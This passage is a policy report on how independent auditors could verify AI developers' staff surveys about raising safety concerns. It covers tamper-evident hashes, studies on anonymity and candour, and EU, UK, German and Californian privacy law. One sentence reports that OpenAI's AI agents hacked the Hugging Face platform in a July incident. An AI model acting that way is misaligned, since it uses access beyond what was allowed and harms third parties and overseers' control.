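A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that standard software calculates from a file. Changing one answer produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the answers. The company can therefore send the hash to the auditor as soon as the survey closes without revealing any answers. When the auditor receives the file months later, they can run the same calculation to check whether the file has changed. Anthropic already uses this method in security work. A reader's comment on Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*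 mentions that the company published hashes of software flaws it planned to disclose later.

The method has some practical traps:

- Opening a file in a spreadsheet and saving it again can change the fingerprint without changing any answers, so the company needs to keep an untouched original.
- If privacy rules mean that the auditor will get a version without names or job titles, the company should fingerprint that version at closing too.
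- One fingerprint should cover the whole file. A row with six answers on a five-point scale has only 15,625 possible combinations, so a computer could find the one that matches a single row's fingerprint almost instantly.

A fingerprint also detects only changes made after the survey closes. If an administrator edited answers while the survey was open, the fingerprint of the edited file would still be valid, though a vendor's edit log might show the change. The fingerprint also would not catch the analyst who turned 60% into 82%, because that analyst never changed the file. To detect that, the auditor needs the written rule or has to recompute the results from the raw responses.

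### Where checks aren't enough

Checks on the invitation list, the exclusions and the arithmetic work well and cost very little. A company that accepts them can run its own survey with little risk that someone will manipulate those steps unnoticed.

They work much less well on the other routes, including those OPM and Anthropic took. A locked questionnaire doesn't help if nobody wrote the question about releases, so the auditor has to write it. An agreed date doesn't help if the company cancels the survey, as OPM did, but an auditor with its own invitation list and platform can still run one. Managers can always speak privately to people whose answers they can see, and the only sure way to prevent that is to keep the answers from them. A company can't withhold a result that the auditor has already sent to the board committee.

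To prevent tampering, the auditor needs to control the questions about raising concerns, the survey date and the answers, and needs the right to report those answers. The company could keep control of the rest of its survey.

Managers could still coach staff on their answers even if an outside body wrote the questions and held the data. The ACGME does both, and residents' scores on its survey were still suspiciously high. An auditor can ask staff whether anyone suggested how to answer, and a few dozen yeses from one division would be strong evidence of coaching. A few noes would be much weaker evidence against it, because a manager who tells a team to say that it feels comfortable can also tell it to deny the conversation.

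## Whether staff answer differently depending on who asks and who can read the answers

An auditor who controls a survey can stop managers from altering the answers, but can't help if an engineer ticks "comfortable" because she is afraid to tick anything else. Supporters of independent surveys say she would be more honest with an outsider, while opponents of giving auditors the raw responses say she would be less honest if she knew an auditor would read her individual answers.

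Both claims could be true. Staff might trust an outside survey firm more than HR but still hold back if they learn that the firm will pass their raw responses to an auditor. The claims also need different evidence. Some experiments changed who ran the survey, and others changed whether anyone could trace an answer to a person.

### Who runs the survey

In a 1956 experiment by Dunnette and Heneman, employees anonymously filled in the same questionnaire. The company's personnel manager ran it for some and a university researcher for others. The manager's group gave significantly more favourable answers, especially on supervisors' behaviour and fair play at work, according to Weinger (1980), *The Effect of Race of the Administrator and Requesting Categorical Demographic Data*, a thesis reviewing the early workplace experiments. This group also wrote fewer and shorter comments.

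This is close to a direct test of the supporters' claim, and the result supports it. But the personnel manager was in the room, which is presumably more intimidating than an emailed link from HR. Weinger doesn't say how large the gap was, so an auditor couldn't use it to correct a figure like the invented company's 80%.

Outsiders don't always get franker answers. The American medical residents in the previous section gave higher scores on a survey by their accreditor, an outsider with power over them, than on an internal one. People may be careful with anyone who can harm them, whether or not that person works for their employer. An auditor can't dismiss an engineer but can write a report that damages the company the engineer partly owns.

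### Whether anyone can trace an answer

Some employers deliberately keep survey answers linked to names. Saari and Scherbaum (2011), in *Identified Employee Surveys*, explain that this lets an employer connect a person's answers with other information about them over time. A developer could use the link to see whether staff who reported feeling unable to speak up later resigned. Saari and Scherbaum also propose professional guidelines for the practice because of its risks.

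Early experiments disagree on whether people answer differently when they give their names. Weinger describes a 1952 study of department store employees that found no significant difference and a 1959 study that found practically none. The researchers in the 1959 study came from an outside survey organisation and had spent months getting to know the staff.

Klein, Maher and Dunnington found in 1967 that employees gave more favourable answers when they were identified than when they were anonymous. They split employees into the two groups either at random as people entered the room or by having each person's manager tell them face to face which group they were in. The gap appeared under both methods but was larger when the manager had told them. It was consistent on questions about salary and top management, but there was little or none on questions about people's own managers. At an AI developer,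 "If I raised a concern, the company would act on it" is largely a question about top management, so answers to it are among the most likely to be inflated.

Rank may also affect how staff answer. In a 1974 mail survey of the US Navy, identified officers endorsed pro-Navy statements more often than anonymous officers did, while enlisted sailors answered much the same either way. Weinger doesn't explain this, but the officers may have had more to lose in their careers. Well-paid AI researchers are probably more like the officers than like department store staff.

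Modern surveys usually identify people through software. *Effects of Personalized Versus Generic Implementation of an Intra-Organizational Online Survey* (Mueller, Straatmann and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment with 815 employees. One group received personal invitations with a password, and the other a general invitation with no login. The two groups felt about equally anonymous, and neither response rates nor answers differed significantly. This is reassuring for a company that wants to send reminders, but it doesn't show how staff would react if the invitation said that a particular person would read their answers.

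Hospital staff are a closer match for employees of AI developers, since they are skilled professionals whose mistakes can hurt people. Perneger, Cullati and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, asked doctors and nurses in Geneva about the patient care they most regretted. They put a tracking number on the return envelopes of 1,100 people and, two months later, sent 500 others envelopes without one. Among eligible staff, 30.3% of the numbered group completed the questionnaire, compared with 35.0% of the others. The numbered group was also more likely to send back an explicit refusal (23.1% against 17.5%).

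Among respondents, the numbered group's answers differed significantly from the other group's on 12 of 105 items, which wasn't clearly more than chance would produce. Seven of the 12 items asked how intensely people felt regret, and the numbered group reported less intense regret on all seven. Perneger and colleagues then pooled their results with six earlier experiments, including one on a patient safety culture survey of hospital staff. In the pooled results, tracking numbers cut participation by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

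At the invented company, 2.4 points would be about 29 of the 1,200 people HR invited. If all 29 would have said they weren't comfortable raising a concern, the reported 80% should have been 76%.

### Soldiers and veterans

The largest gap comes from the US Army, whose routine mental health screening after deployment is not anonymous. When researchers gave returning soldiers similar questions anonymously, the soldiers were two to four times as likely to report problems, according to Fox News. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner, one of the researchers, pointed to soldiers' worries about their careers and what others would think of them. About a fifth of those who screened positive for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder said they had been uncomfortable answering the routine screening honestly.

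The researchers didn't assign soldiers to the two versions at random, and only 1,712 of the 2,500 they invited took the anonymous version. The routine screening could also lead to a referral, so the two versions differed in their consequences as well as in whether they asked for a name.

In a British study, *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) surveyed 611 military personnel in Iraq. The questionnaires were identical except that every second one asked for the person's name, service number and address. The same research team collected both versions and promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers.

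| Answer | Identified | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| "Leaders discourage the use of mental health services" | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| "I would be seen as weak" | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| "My leaders would blame me" | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| "It would affect my career" | 41.1% | 41.8% |

The first three gaps are statistically significant and the last two are not. The PTSD figures rest on only 5 and 15 people, but the ratio between them is similar to the American one. People seem willing to say they expect trouble even with their name on the form, but less willing to admit something about themselves or criticise their leaders.

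In a developer's survey, identifying respondents might shift answers to the question about comfort by a few points but have a proportionally much larger effect on rarer admissions. Suppose 5% of staff kept a serious concern to themselves in the past year. If identification had the same effect on them as on the British soldiers with PTSD symptoms, fewer than 2% of staff would report having done so.

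More reports of a sensitive experience don't always mean more honest answers. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 324 male veterans to three levels of privacy and asked about sexual abuse, among other things. The rate of reported abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and was highest at the middle level. Murdoch and colleagues think privacy may change who responds as much as how truthfully they answer.

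For the same reason, an employer learns little from making names optional. In *Attitude Profiles of Anonymous Responders*, Koslowsky and Bar Zeev asked 101 employees of two Israeli corporations for their names at the end of a questionnaire. Those who gave their names had different attitudes from those who didn't, but the two groups might have differed just as much if nobody had asked.

### What the invitation promises

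Opponents of auditor access worry about the sentence in the survey invitation that tells staff an auditor will read their answers. The most similar experiments varied how strongly a survey promised confidentiality. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) combined these experiments in *Confidentiality assurances and response* and found that stronger promises did not improve response in general, but did improve it slightly when the questions were sensitive.

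Even a warning that answers will be made public may not deter many people from responding. In a 1970s experiment on census confidentiality, one group was told that their answers would stay confidential forever and another that the answers would be made public. Refusals rose only very slightly as the promise of confidentiality weakened. However, these people were answering a government survey at home, and their employer had no interest in what they said.

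A long promise of confidentiality can also discourage responses. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes experiments in which elaborate assurances made people less willing to take part in surveys that weren't sensitive, apparently because they expected embarrassing questions. In a telephone survey, more people skipped the income question after a reminder about confidentiality. A notice about auditor access should therefore be short.

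Mayer also reports a 1984 survey in which better-educated people were more likely to say that a promise of confidentiality would make a difference, and more likely to say that nobody could guarantee confidentiality. Staff at AI developers may be especially hard to reassure, since many of them could identify the person behind a numbered response in a few minutes.

### What staff at AI developers have to lose

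In their paper on compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggested that staff might hold back from reviewers because of fear of retaliation, shared financial rewards or confidentiality agreements. Having an outside body run the survey would affect each of these differently.

Independent administration helps most with retaliation, because managers can't retaliate over answers they never see. It does much less about financial pressure. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

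An engineer with $2 million in equity could do almost nothing to protect it by lying on a survey. If she thought a bad result would lower the company's value by 1%, she would expect to lose $20,000, but her answer is one of 630 and moves the result by less than 0.2 points. Loyalty to colleagues who also own shares is probably a stronger reason to give a flattering answer, and it would affect an auditor's survey as much as HR's.

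Confidentiality agreements could make staff less candid in an outside survey than in an internal one. An engineer can describe a flaw in a monitoring system to HR without breaching her duty of secrecy, but may not be sure that she can tell an auditor. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. The company can reduce this uncertainty by stating in the survey invitation that staff are free to answer despite such agreements.

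Some evidence on fear comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 13 of the 30, and doubt that anyone would act had discouraged at least 12. Excluding the many cases where the evidence was too thin to tell, the shares are 13 of 18 and 12 of 17, or about seven in ten for each. At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation.

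Everyone in this sample eventually spoke up, and most became well known for it, so the figures can't show how often fear keeps people silent. They do suggest that doubt that speaking up will help is about as common as fear, and anonymity doesn't remove that doubt. An engineer may think an anonymous answer to HR is safe but pointless, and might take more trouble over a survey whose results go straight to the board. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider, perhaps because insiders had done nothing.

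### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the White House accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which gave its staff a new reason to be careful with outsiders. The company said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and say their contact with outside parties was within the scope of their jobs.

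*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives the fullest account of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni's side. Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator looking into a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

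Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers and are openly critical of OpenAI. They say the company repeated its claim on social media without giving further evidence. Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right.

Remaining staff who believe Balesni may think that talking to outside evaluators is dangerous, while those who believe OpenAI may conclude that it is easy to break the rules on sharing information. Both groups have a reason to leave an auditor's comment box empty. This is probably the best argument against auditor access, although it applies much less to a tick-box answer that nobody at the company can see.

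### Likely direction and size

The evidence mostly suggests that staff are franker when their employer isn't watching and when the person asking has no power over them. On ordinary questions of opinion, the gap ranges from zero in Mueller and colleagues' study to about 12 points on one item in the British study. A gap of five points would take the invented company from 80% to 75%, below the pass mark the Baker Panel used at BP's refineries. For admissions that few people make, the measured rate could be off by a factor of two or more.

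None of these experiments directly supports the opponents' claim, because none told employees that an auditor would read their answers. Most compared identified forms with anonymous ones, but an auditor would normally read a file without names, so for most staff the effect of auditor access should be smaller than the gaps above. It would be largest for people who know they could be identified even without their names, such as the only recent recruit on the London training team.

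The effect of giving an auditor access also depends on who can already read the answers. On a Glint survey with the export switched on, HR can see who wrote what, so adding an auditor gives staff little more to fear. If only a vendor holds the answers, staff may notice that the auditor is a new reader.

### An experiment that would settle it

A developer and its auditor could test both claims in one survey by sending different invitations to different staff. The auditor would randomly assign the invented company's 1,500 employees and contractors to four groups of 375.

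| Who holds the answers | Invitation says the auditor sees only averages | Invitation says the auditor reads individual answers without names |
|---|---|---|
| HR | Group A | Group B |
| An outside survey firm | Group C | Group D |

All four groups would get the same questions, dates and reminders. Comparing the groups surveyed by an outsider with those surveyed by the company would show whether staff are franker with an outsider. Comparing the groups whose answers an auditor can read with the other two would show whether that access makes staff less frank. The auditor should look at the share who say they are comfortable, the share who admit they kept quiet, the length of the comments and the response rate.

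The invitations would have to be true, so HR would hold the answers from groups A and B. A false promise would be unfair to staff and, if they found out, would undermine later surveys.

One company might have too few staff for this experiment. If 55% responded, each side of the comparison would have about 410 answers, enough to reliably detect a gap of eight or nine points, such as 80% versus 72%. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,100 answers on each side, or roughly 4,000 invitations in total, so several developers would have to run the same experiment.

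Colleagues would also compare invitations, and those who found they had been promised different things might trust neither promise. The auditor could instead assign each team to a single group, but would then need even more participants.

To find out whether the invitations changed who responded, the auditor could use a method from Murdoch and colleagues. They put a code on each questionnaire for broad characteristics that many veterans shared, such as age group and branch of service. This let them compare people who responded with people who didn't, without identifying anyone. They disguised the code as part of a return address, which would be a bad idea in a staff survey about trust. The auditor should tell staff what the code means and use only broad categories, such as division.

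A group with more complaints isn't necessarily more honest, so the auditor also needs a question with a known answer. The survey could include a question on whether people had used the company's reporting channel in the past year, and the auditor could compare each group's total with the channel's records. Since people were assigned to groups at random, about the same share of each group should have used it. If the groups whose answers HR held reported far less use than the others, some of their members were probably hiding it. This only works if enough people have used the channel for the difference to show.

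## Privacy law on giving auditors individual responses

The invitations in that experiment would have to tell staff truthfully who would read their answers. Employers in the EU and the UK have a similar legal duty when they pass survey responses to an auditor. There and in California, an external auditor may read item-level responses, but the developer has to meet most of the conditions before the survey opens.

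The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in nearly the same form after leaving the EU. It covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover truly anonymous answers, but most staff surveys are only confidential, so the GDPR normally applies.

### Who is responsible for the answers

The GDPR distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's instructions. A developer that surveys its staff is a controller, and its survey vendor is normally a processor.

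The auditor could be either a controller or a processor. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, use an audit firm as an example. A firm that decides for itself what data it needs and how long to keep it, as auditing laws often require, is a controller. If no law sets out the firm's duties and the client gives it detailed instructions, it may be only a processor.

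An AI developer's auditor is closer to the line between controller and processor than a financial auditor is, because no statute sets out its duties. If the contract specified which columns the auditor could open and what it could calculate, a regulator might well call it a processor. An auditor that chooses its own tests is a controller and needs its own legal basis for reading the answers.

### Consent and legitimate interests

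Controllers need one of a short list of legal bases to use personal data. Consent is one, but it is usually weak between an employer and its staff, because it must be freely given and an employee who depends on the company for her salary may not feel able to refuse. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time, so the auditor could lose responses during the audit. Making the survey voluntary solves only part of the problem, because employees who freely choose to answer may still have no say in who later reads their answers.

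A law that obliged developers to hand over survey responses would be a simpler basis, but the EU Code is voluntary and the White House accord isn't binding. That leaves legitimate interests, which requires a company to answer three questions:

- Does it have a genuine and lawful reason to use the data? Checking a claim about safety culture should qualify.
- Does it need this data for that reason? The auditor of the invented company could not have tested the 30 deleted responses with averages alone, so it needs the rows, but it doesn't need names.
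- Do the interests of staff outweigh the company's? Retaliation is the main danger, so the answer depends on who else can open the file.

Replacing names with codes makes it easier to rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis, according to the EDPB's 2025 guidelines on pseudonymisation, as reported in Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). Staff can still object to the use of their data, and the company must then show compelling reasons to continue.

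The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of interests for which a company can use personal data without weighing them against the interests of the people the data is about. The list includes preventing crime and responding to emergencies, but not auditing a staff survey.

### A survey announced for another purpose

A developer may want to give its new auditor the responses to an earlier survey that it ran "to improve working life". The GDPR bars companies from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. To decide whether the audit is compatible, the company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what staff would have expected, how sensitive the answers are, what could happen to respondents, and what safeguards it has. Replacing names with codes is one safeguard that counts in its favour.

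An engineer who answered survey questions about the canteen and her workload probably wouldn't mind an accountant checking the averages, but she might mind a good deal if the survey asked about her manager and the auditor wanted her individual answers. If the company decides that the audit is compatible with the survey's original purpose, it still has to tell staff about the new use of their answers beforehand. If it relied on consent to collect the answers, it would normally need to ask again.

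Running a short new survey with a proper notice may be easier than defending the use of the old one, and the auditor could also choose the questions.

The developer may also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how the company will reduce them. The GDPR requires one when a use of data is likely to create a high risk. Regulators have published nine signs of high risk and generally expect an assessment when a project shows two. One sign is the use of data about vulnerable people, who include employees because they depend on their employer. Matching survey answers with HR records can be another. The assessment is also a good place to record which columns the auditor will receive and why.

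### EDPS v SRB

The leading case on giving coded opinions to an outside firm concerned 1,104 written comments shared with Deloitte (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*).

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the rescue of Banco Popular Español. It hired Deloitte to estimate whether the bank's shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. The SRB then invited them to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation.

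People first registered with proof of their identity and investment. In November 2018, the SRB sent those who qualified a personal link to an online form with seven questions. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people, and each comment got a random 33-digit code. The SRB staff who read the comments could not see the identity documents or the list that connected codes to people.

Filtering and removing duplicates left 3,730 comments. In June 2019 the SRB gave Deloitte the 1,104 about its valuation, on a secure server that only a few Deloitte staff could open. Deloitte never received the identity data.

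Most staff surveys with personal links work in a similar way, and an auditor who received coded rows would be in Deloitte's position.

Several participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules at EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB in June 2020. On review, it dropped the reprimand because of the SRB's safeguards but still found a breach. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling and sent the case back to the General Court to decide a remaining argument about good administration. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

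**Opinions relate to their authors.** Personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person whose thinking they express, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's digest of the judgment. The Court of Justice therefore disagreed with the General Court, which had faulted the EDPS for not examining the content, purpose or effect of the comments before deciding that they related to particular people.

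An employee's survey answers are therefore information about that employee, even when they describe the company. An engineer who writes "My manager would bury a safety report" is describing a manager but also expressing their own opinion. A rating of 2 on a five-point scale is presumably an opinion as well.

The court held that coded data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it, rejecting the EDPS's argument that it is personal as long as a key exists somewhere. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but they might not have been personal data for Deloitte. That depended on whether Deloitte could undo the coding or identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information. The court also held that coded data becomes personal when a company gives it to someone who has realistic means of identifying people.

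This test may be harder for an auditor to pass than it was for Deloitte. The auditor has probably compared the invitation list with payroll, so it could quickly identify the person in row 0412, the recent recruit on the London training team.

Dividing the work between two teams inside the audit firm may not help, because the comments in the SRB case were still personal data for the SRB as a whole, even though the staff who read them couldn't see who had written them. The developer would do better to remove some columns, or to have internal audit check the payroll list so that the outside firm never receives it.

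The auditor also has to be careful about sharing rows. If it copied row 0412 into a report to the board committee, and a committee member knew the London team, the row would become personal data again.

**The company has to name recipients when it collects the answers.** The SRB argued that it had no duty to mention Deloitte if the comments weren't personal data in Deloitte's hands. The court held that this duty belongs to the relationship between the person who answers and the organisation that asks, so it depends on whether the data is personal for that organisation at the time of collection. The court explained that people need to know who may receive their answers so they can decide whether to give them.

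This is the most important ruling for a staff survey because it requires the developer to tell staff about the auditor when they answer, even if the auditor could never identify anyone. The GDPR lets the developer name either the recipient or a category of recipients, so one that hasn't yet chosen a firm could write "an independent external auditor".

UK courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice gave it after the UK left the EU. The UK regulator's guidance already accepts that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. It is also a crime in the UK to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people from de-identified data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it, so an auditor who tried to identify a respondent this way could be prosecuted.

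### What EU regulators have done since

The EDPB published its draft pseudonymisation guidelines in January 2025, eight months before the ruling. According to Society for Computers & Law's summary, coded data remains personal if the controller "or someone else" can link it back to an individual. That is hard to reconcile with the court's view that whether coded data is personal depends on who holds it. The EDPB was still revising the guidelines in February 2026, when it reported on a meeting with outside experts. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, the participants debated whether a company needs a separate legal basis to pass coded data to someone else. A careful developer would make sure it had one before giving auditors coded survey responses.

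A newer draft adopts the court's approach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, explain how to decide whether data is anonymous for a particular organisation. They propose three tests, and data that passes all of them is safely anonymous. Mondaq's *Schrödinger's Data?* (2026) describes them roughly as follows:

- no combination of details belongs to only one person;
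- nobody can link a record to other data about the same person;
- nobody can deduce specific and meaningful personal information about an individual.

Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but the company has to look further into whether anyone could realistically single people out.

The invented company's file could easily fail the test on combinations. Eight divisions, four bands for length of service and three offices make 96 combinations for 630 rows, an average of between six and seven rows each. Staff aren't spread evenly, so some combinations would contain one person. Removing length of service would leave 24 combinations with an average of about 26 rows each, but the auditor could no longer tell whether new staff were the nervous ones.

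The draft also treats auditors differently depending on their role. It contrasts a shop that sends customer records to an agency for analysis with a hospital that sends coded patient records to an independent research institute. The agency works on the shop's behalf, so the records are personal data for the agency if the shop can identify the customers. The institute decides for itself how to use the records, so whether they are personal data for the institute depends on what it can do with them.

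An auditor that acts independently is more like the institute, while one that follows the developer's instructions is more like the agency. The developer could therefore increase the auditor's GDPR duties by controlling the audit too closely.

Lawyers have criticised this rule. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) questions why the same file should be anonymous when it goes to an independent firm but fully regulated when it goes to a processor. The Court of Justice didn't settle the matter, because the EDPS suggested only on appeal that Deloitte was the SRB's processor, which was too late for the court to consider it.

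### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the court's approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no realistic means of identifying the person it relates to.

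Under the Commission's wording, which went further than the judgment on this point, information would not become personal data for an organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone. An auditor that couldn't identify respondents would therefore have had less reason to worry about who read its report.

In February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) strongly urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, saying it was out of line with the court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), that position would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when coded data is personal. The law firm thinks Article 25a reflects both the SRB judgment and the EDPB's draft.

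Privacy campaigners see the Council's text differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which draws on the Austrian campaign group noyb, reports that under it, pseudonyms such as user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR and companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data was personal.

None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their position. The Council would also lighten companies' duty to inform people in low-risk situations. A developer shouldn't count on that lighter duty for a survey about reporting its managers, since staff could lose their jobs if the answers reached the wrong person.

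### German works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights over some of the employer's decisions. Section 94 of the Works Constitution Act requires the council's consent to staff questionnaires. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Section 87 gives the council a say over technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance, and German courts apply this to systems merely capable of monitoring. Section 87 also covers rules on conduct at work and on health protection.

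These rights don't extend to every survey. In *1 ABR 13/17* (December 2018), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered a voluntary "Employee Opinion Survey" that an outside firm ran across a corporate group. Staff could answer online or on paper. The group's works council claimed rights under sections 87 and 94, and the court dismissed its appeal against a decision by a lower court in Cologne.

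That case concerned a council for the whole group, so a local council challenging a different survey might still succeed. Its claim would be strongest if HR could trace answers to individual employees, because the survey platform could then be used to monitor staff.

A developer with a works council in Munich should probably seek a written agreement with it, whatever the exact legal position. The agreement could list the columns the auditor will see, ban HR from opening the file and set a deletion date. It could also make staff more willing to answer, since their elected representatives would have checked the arrangements. But conciliation can take months, and developers that signed the White House accord plan to hire their auditors by the end of December.

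### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act protects the personal information of California residents, and since 1 January 2023 it has fully applied to employees, job applicants and contractors. Companies that do business in the state have to comply if their annual revenue is above about $26.6 million, which every leading AI developer exceeds.

Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't require a legal basis for each use of data, so a developer can share responses with an auditor without getting consent or assessing legitimate interests. It does have to tell staff, when or before it collects their answers, what kinds of information it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it. Its use of the answers also has to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context in which it collected them. A developer that told staff a survey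 was about the canteen would have a problem under both laws if it then shared the answers for an unrelated audit.

The contract with the auditor matters more in California. Giving personal information to an outsider in exchange for money or something else of value can count as a sale, which would give staff the right to opt out. The developer can avoid that argument by making the auditor a "contractor" under the Act, with an agreement that:

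- states the specific purposes for which the auditor may use the answers;
- bans the auditor from selling them, or from using them for anything else;
- generally bans it from combining them with personal information from other clients;
- requires it to protect the answers as the Act demands, and to say so if it no longer can;
- lets the developer check that it is complying.

The ban on combining data could be awkward for an auditor that works for several developers and wants to compare their staff. The auditor could compare averages instead, because the Act doesn't treat aggregate figures as personal information. The developer's right to check the auditor is also awkward because it lets the company under audit inspect part of the auditor's work. The contract should limit these checks to security and data handling.

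The Act allows disclosures to contractors only for listed business purposes. The list covers auditing mainly in connection with advertising, but it also includes work to verify the quality or safety of a company's service. A survey about whether staff would report a dangerous model arguably fits that description, though the drafters probably weren't thinking of surveys.

Deidentified information falls outside the Act. To meet the definition, information must be such that nobody can reasonably use it to infer things about a particular person or link it to them. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent re-identification, publicly commit not to attempt it, and bind every recipient by contract to follow the same rules. A survey file with the names removed would not qualify if the developer never published that commitment, however good the anonymisation was. A coded file is unlikely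 to qualify while the developer or its vendor can still use the key.

### One survey in San Francisco, London and Munich

Suppose the invented company has 1,200 employees in San Francisco, London and Munich, 100 of them in Munich, and the auditor chooses its own methods. The table shows the main conditions for giving the auditor individual responses under three designs.

| Office | Anonymous answers | Coded answers, key held by the vendor | Named answers |
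|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Public commitment not to re-identify, and a contract that binds the auditor to it | Notice to staff and a contractor agreement | The same, with more harm to staff if the file leaks |
| London | None, if nobody can realistically identify a respondent | Notice that mentions the auditor, legitimate interests, probably an impact assessment | The same, but the company has to justify the names |
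| Munich | As in London, though a works council may still claim a say | As in London, and probably an agreement with the works council | As in London, with the works council in its strongest position |

**Anonymous answers** are collected through one link that everyone shares. This design makes it legally easiest to give the auditor access, provided the file really is anonymous. At the company's overall response rate, Munich would return about 53 answers. Split by eight divisions and four bands for length of service, that is an average of fewer than two answers per combination, so the company would have to drop a column or merge Munich with London. In all three designs, comments and very small teams need extra care, because either can identify someone whose name isn't in the file.

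Even if responses are anonymised, the company should mention the auditor in the invitation, so that staff know who might read their answers if the anonymisation proves flawed. The main drawback of anonymisation is that nobody can check who answered.

In a coded survey, the vendor sends personal links, keeps the key that matches codes to names, and gives the auditor the coded rows. The company has to treat the answers as personal data in London and Munich, even if no manager ever sees a row, because the vendor holds the key on its behalf. The contract should prevent the company from asking for the key, since some vendors will identify a respondent at the employer's request.

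Individual responses may be anonymous for the auditor if it has no staff list. The auditor would then have fewer obligations, such as finding its own legal basis, but little would change for the company, which must still give staff the notice. It would be simplest for both to assume that the GDPR applies. If the auditor reads the Munich responses in San Francisco, the company also needs an approved way to send personal data out of the EU, such as the EU's standard contractual clauses.

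The auditor could hire the survey firm itself, so the company never has the answers. The auditor would then be a controller with access to the key, and would have to inform staff and handle their requests. The company might still share legal responsibility. The EDPB's draft cites a Court of Justice ruling that an organisation can be a joint controller of data it can't access if it helps decide why and how others process it.

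No law in San Francisco, London or Munich flatly forbids giving an auditor named answers, but in London and Munich the company would have to explain why the auditor needs names, and it is hard to think of a good reason. Coded rows are enough to recompute a percentage or compare divisions. The auditor might want to ask a sample of people whether they really answered, but the vendor could forward that message without telling the auditor who they were, and sealed envelopes with single-use codes would make this check unnecessary. In San Francisco the legal conditions would be much the same as for coded answers, so staff there would have to rely more on the company's good sense.

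The company could run a different design in each office, but the results would be hard to compare because people may answer differently when they can be identified. Using the coded design on Munich's terms everywhere would avoid that problem, and the extra work is mostly paperwork. The next survey invitation can include the wording about an independent external auditor even if the company has not yet signed a contract with one.

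## Contracts, legal privilege and court orders

A developer can promise staff that only an auditor will read their individual answers, but the promise doesn't bind a court. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company, its survey vendor or the auditor to hand the answers over. An American company can resist such an order by running the survey through its lawyers, but that makes the answers harder for an auditor to use.

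### Questionnaires sent by company lawyers

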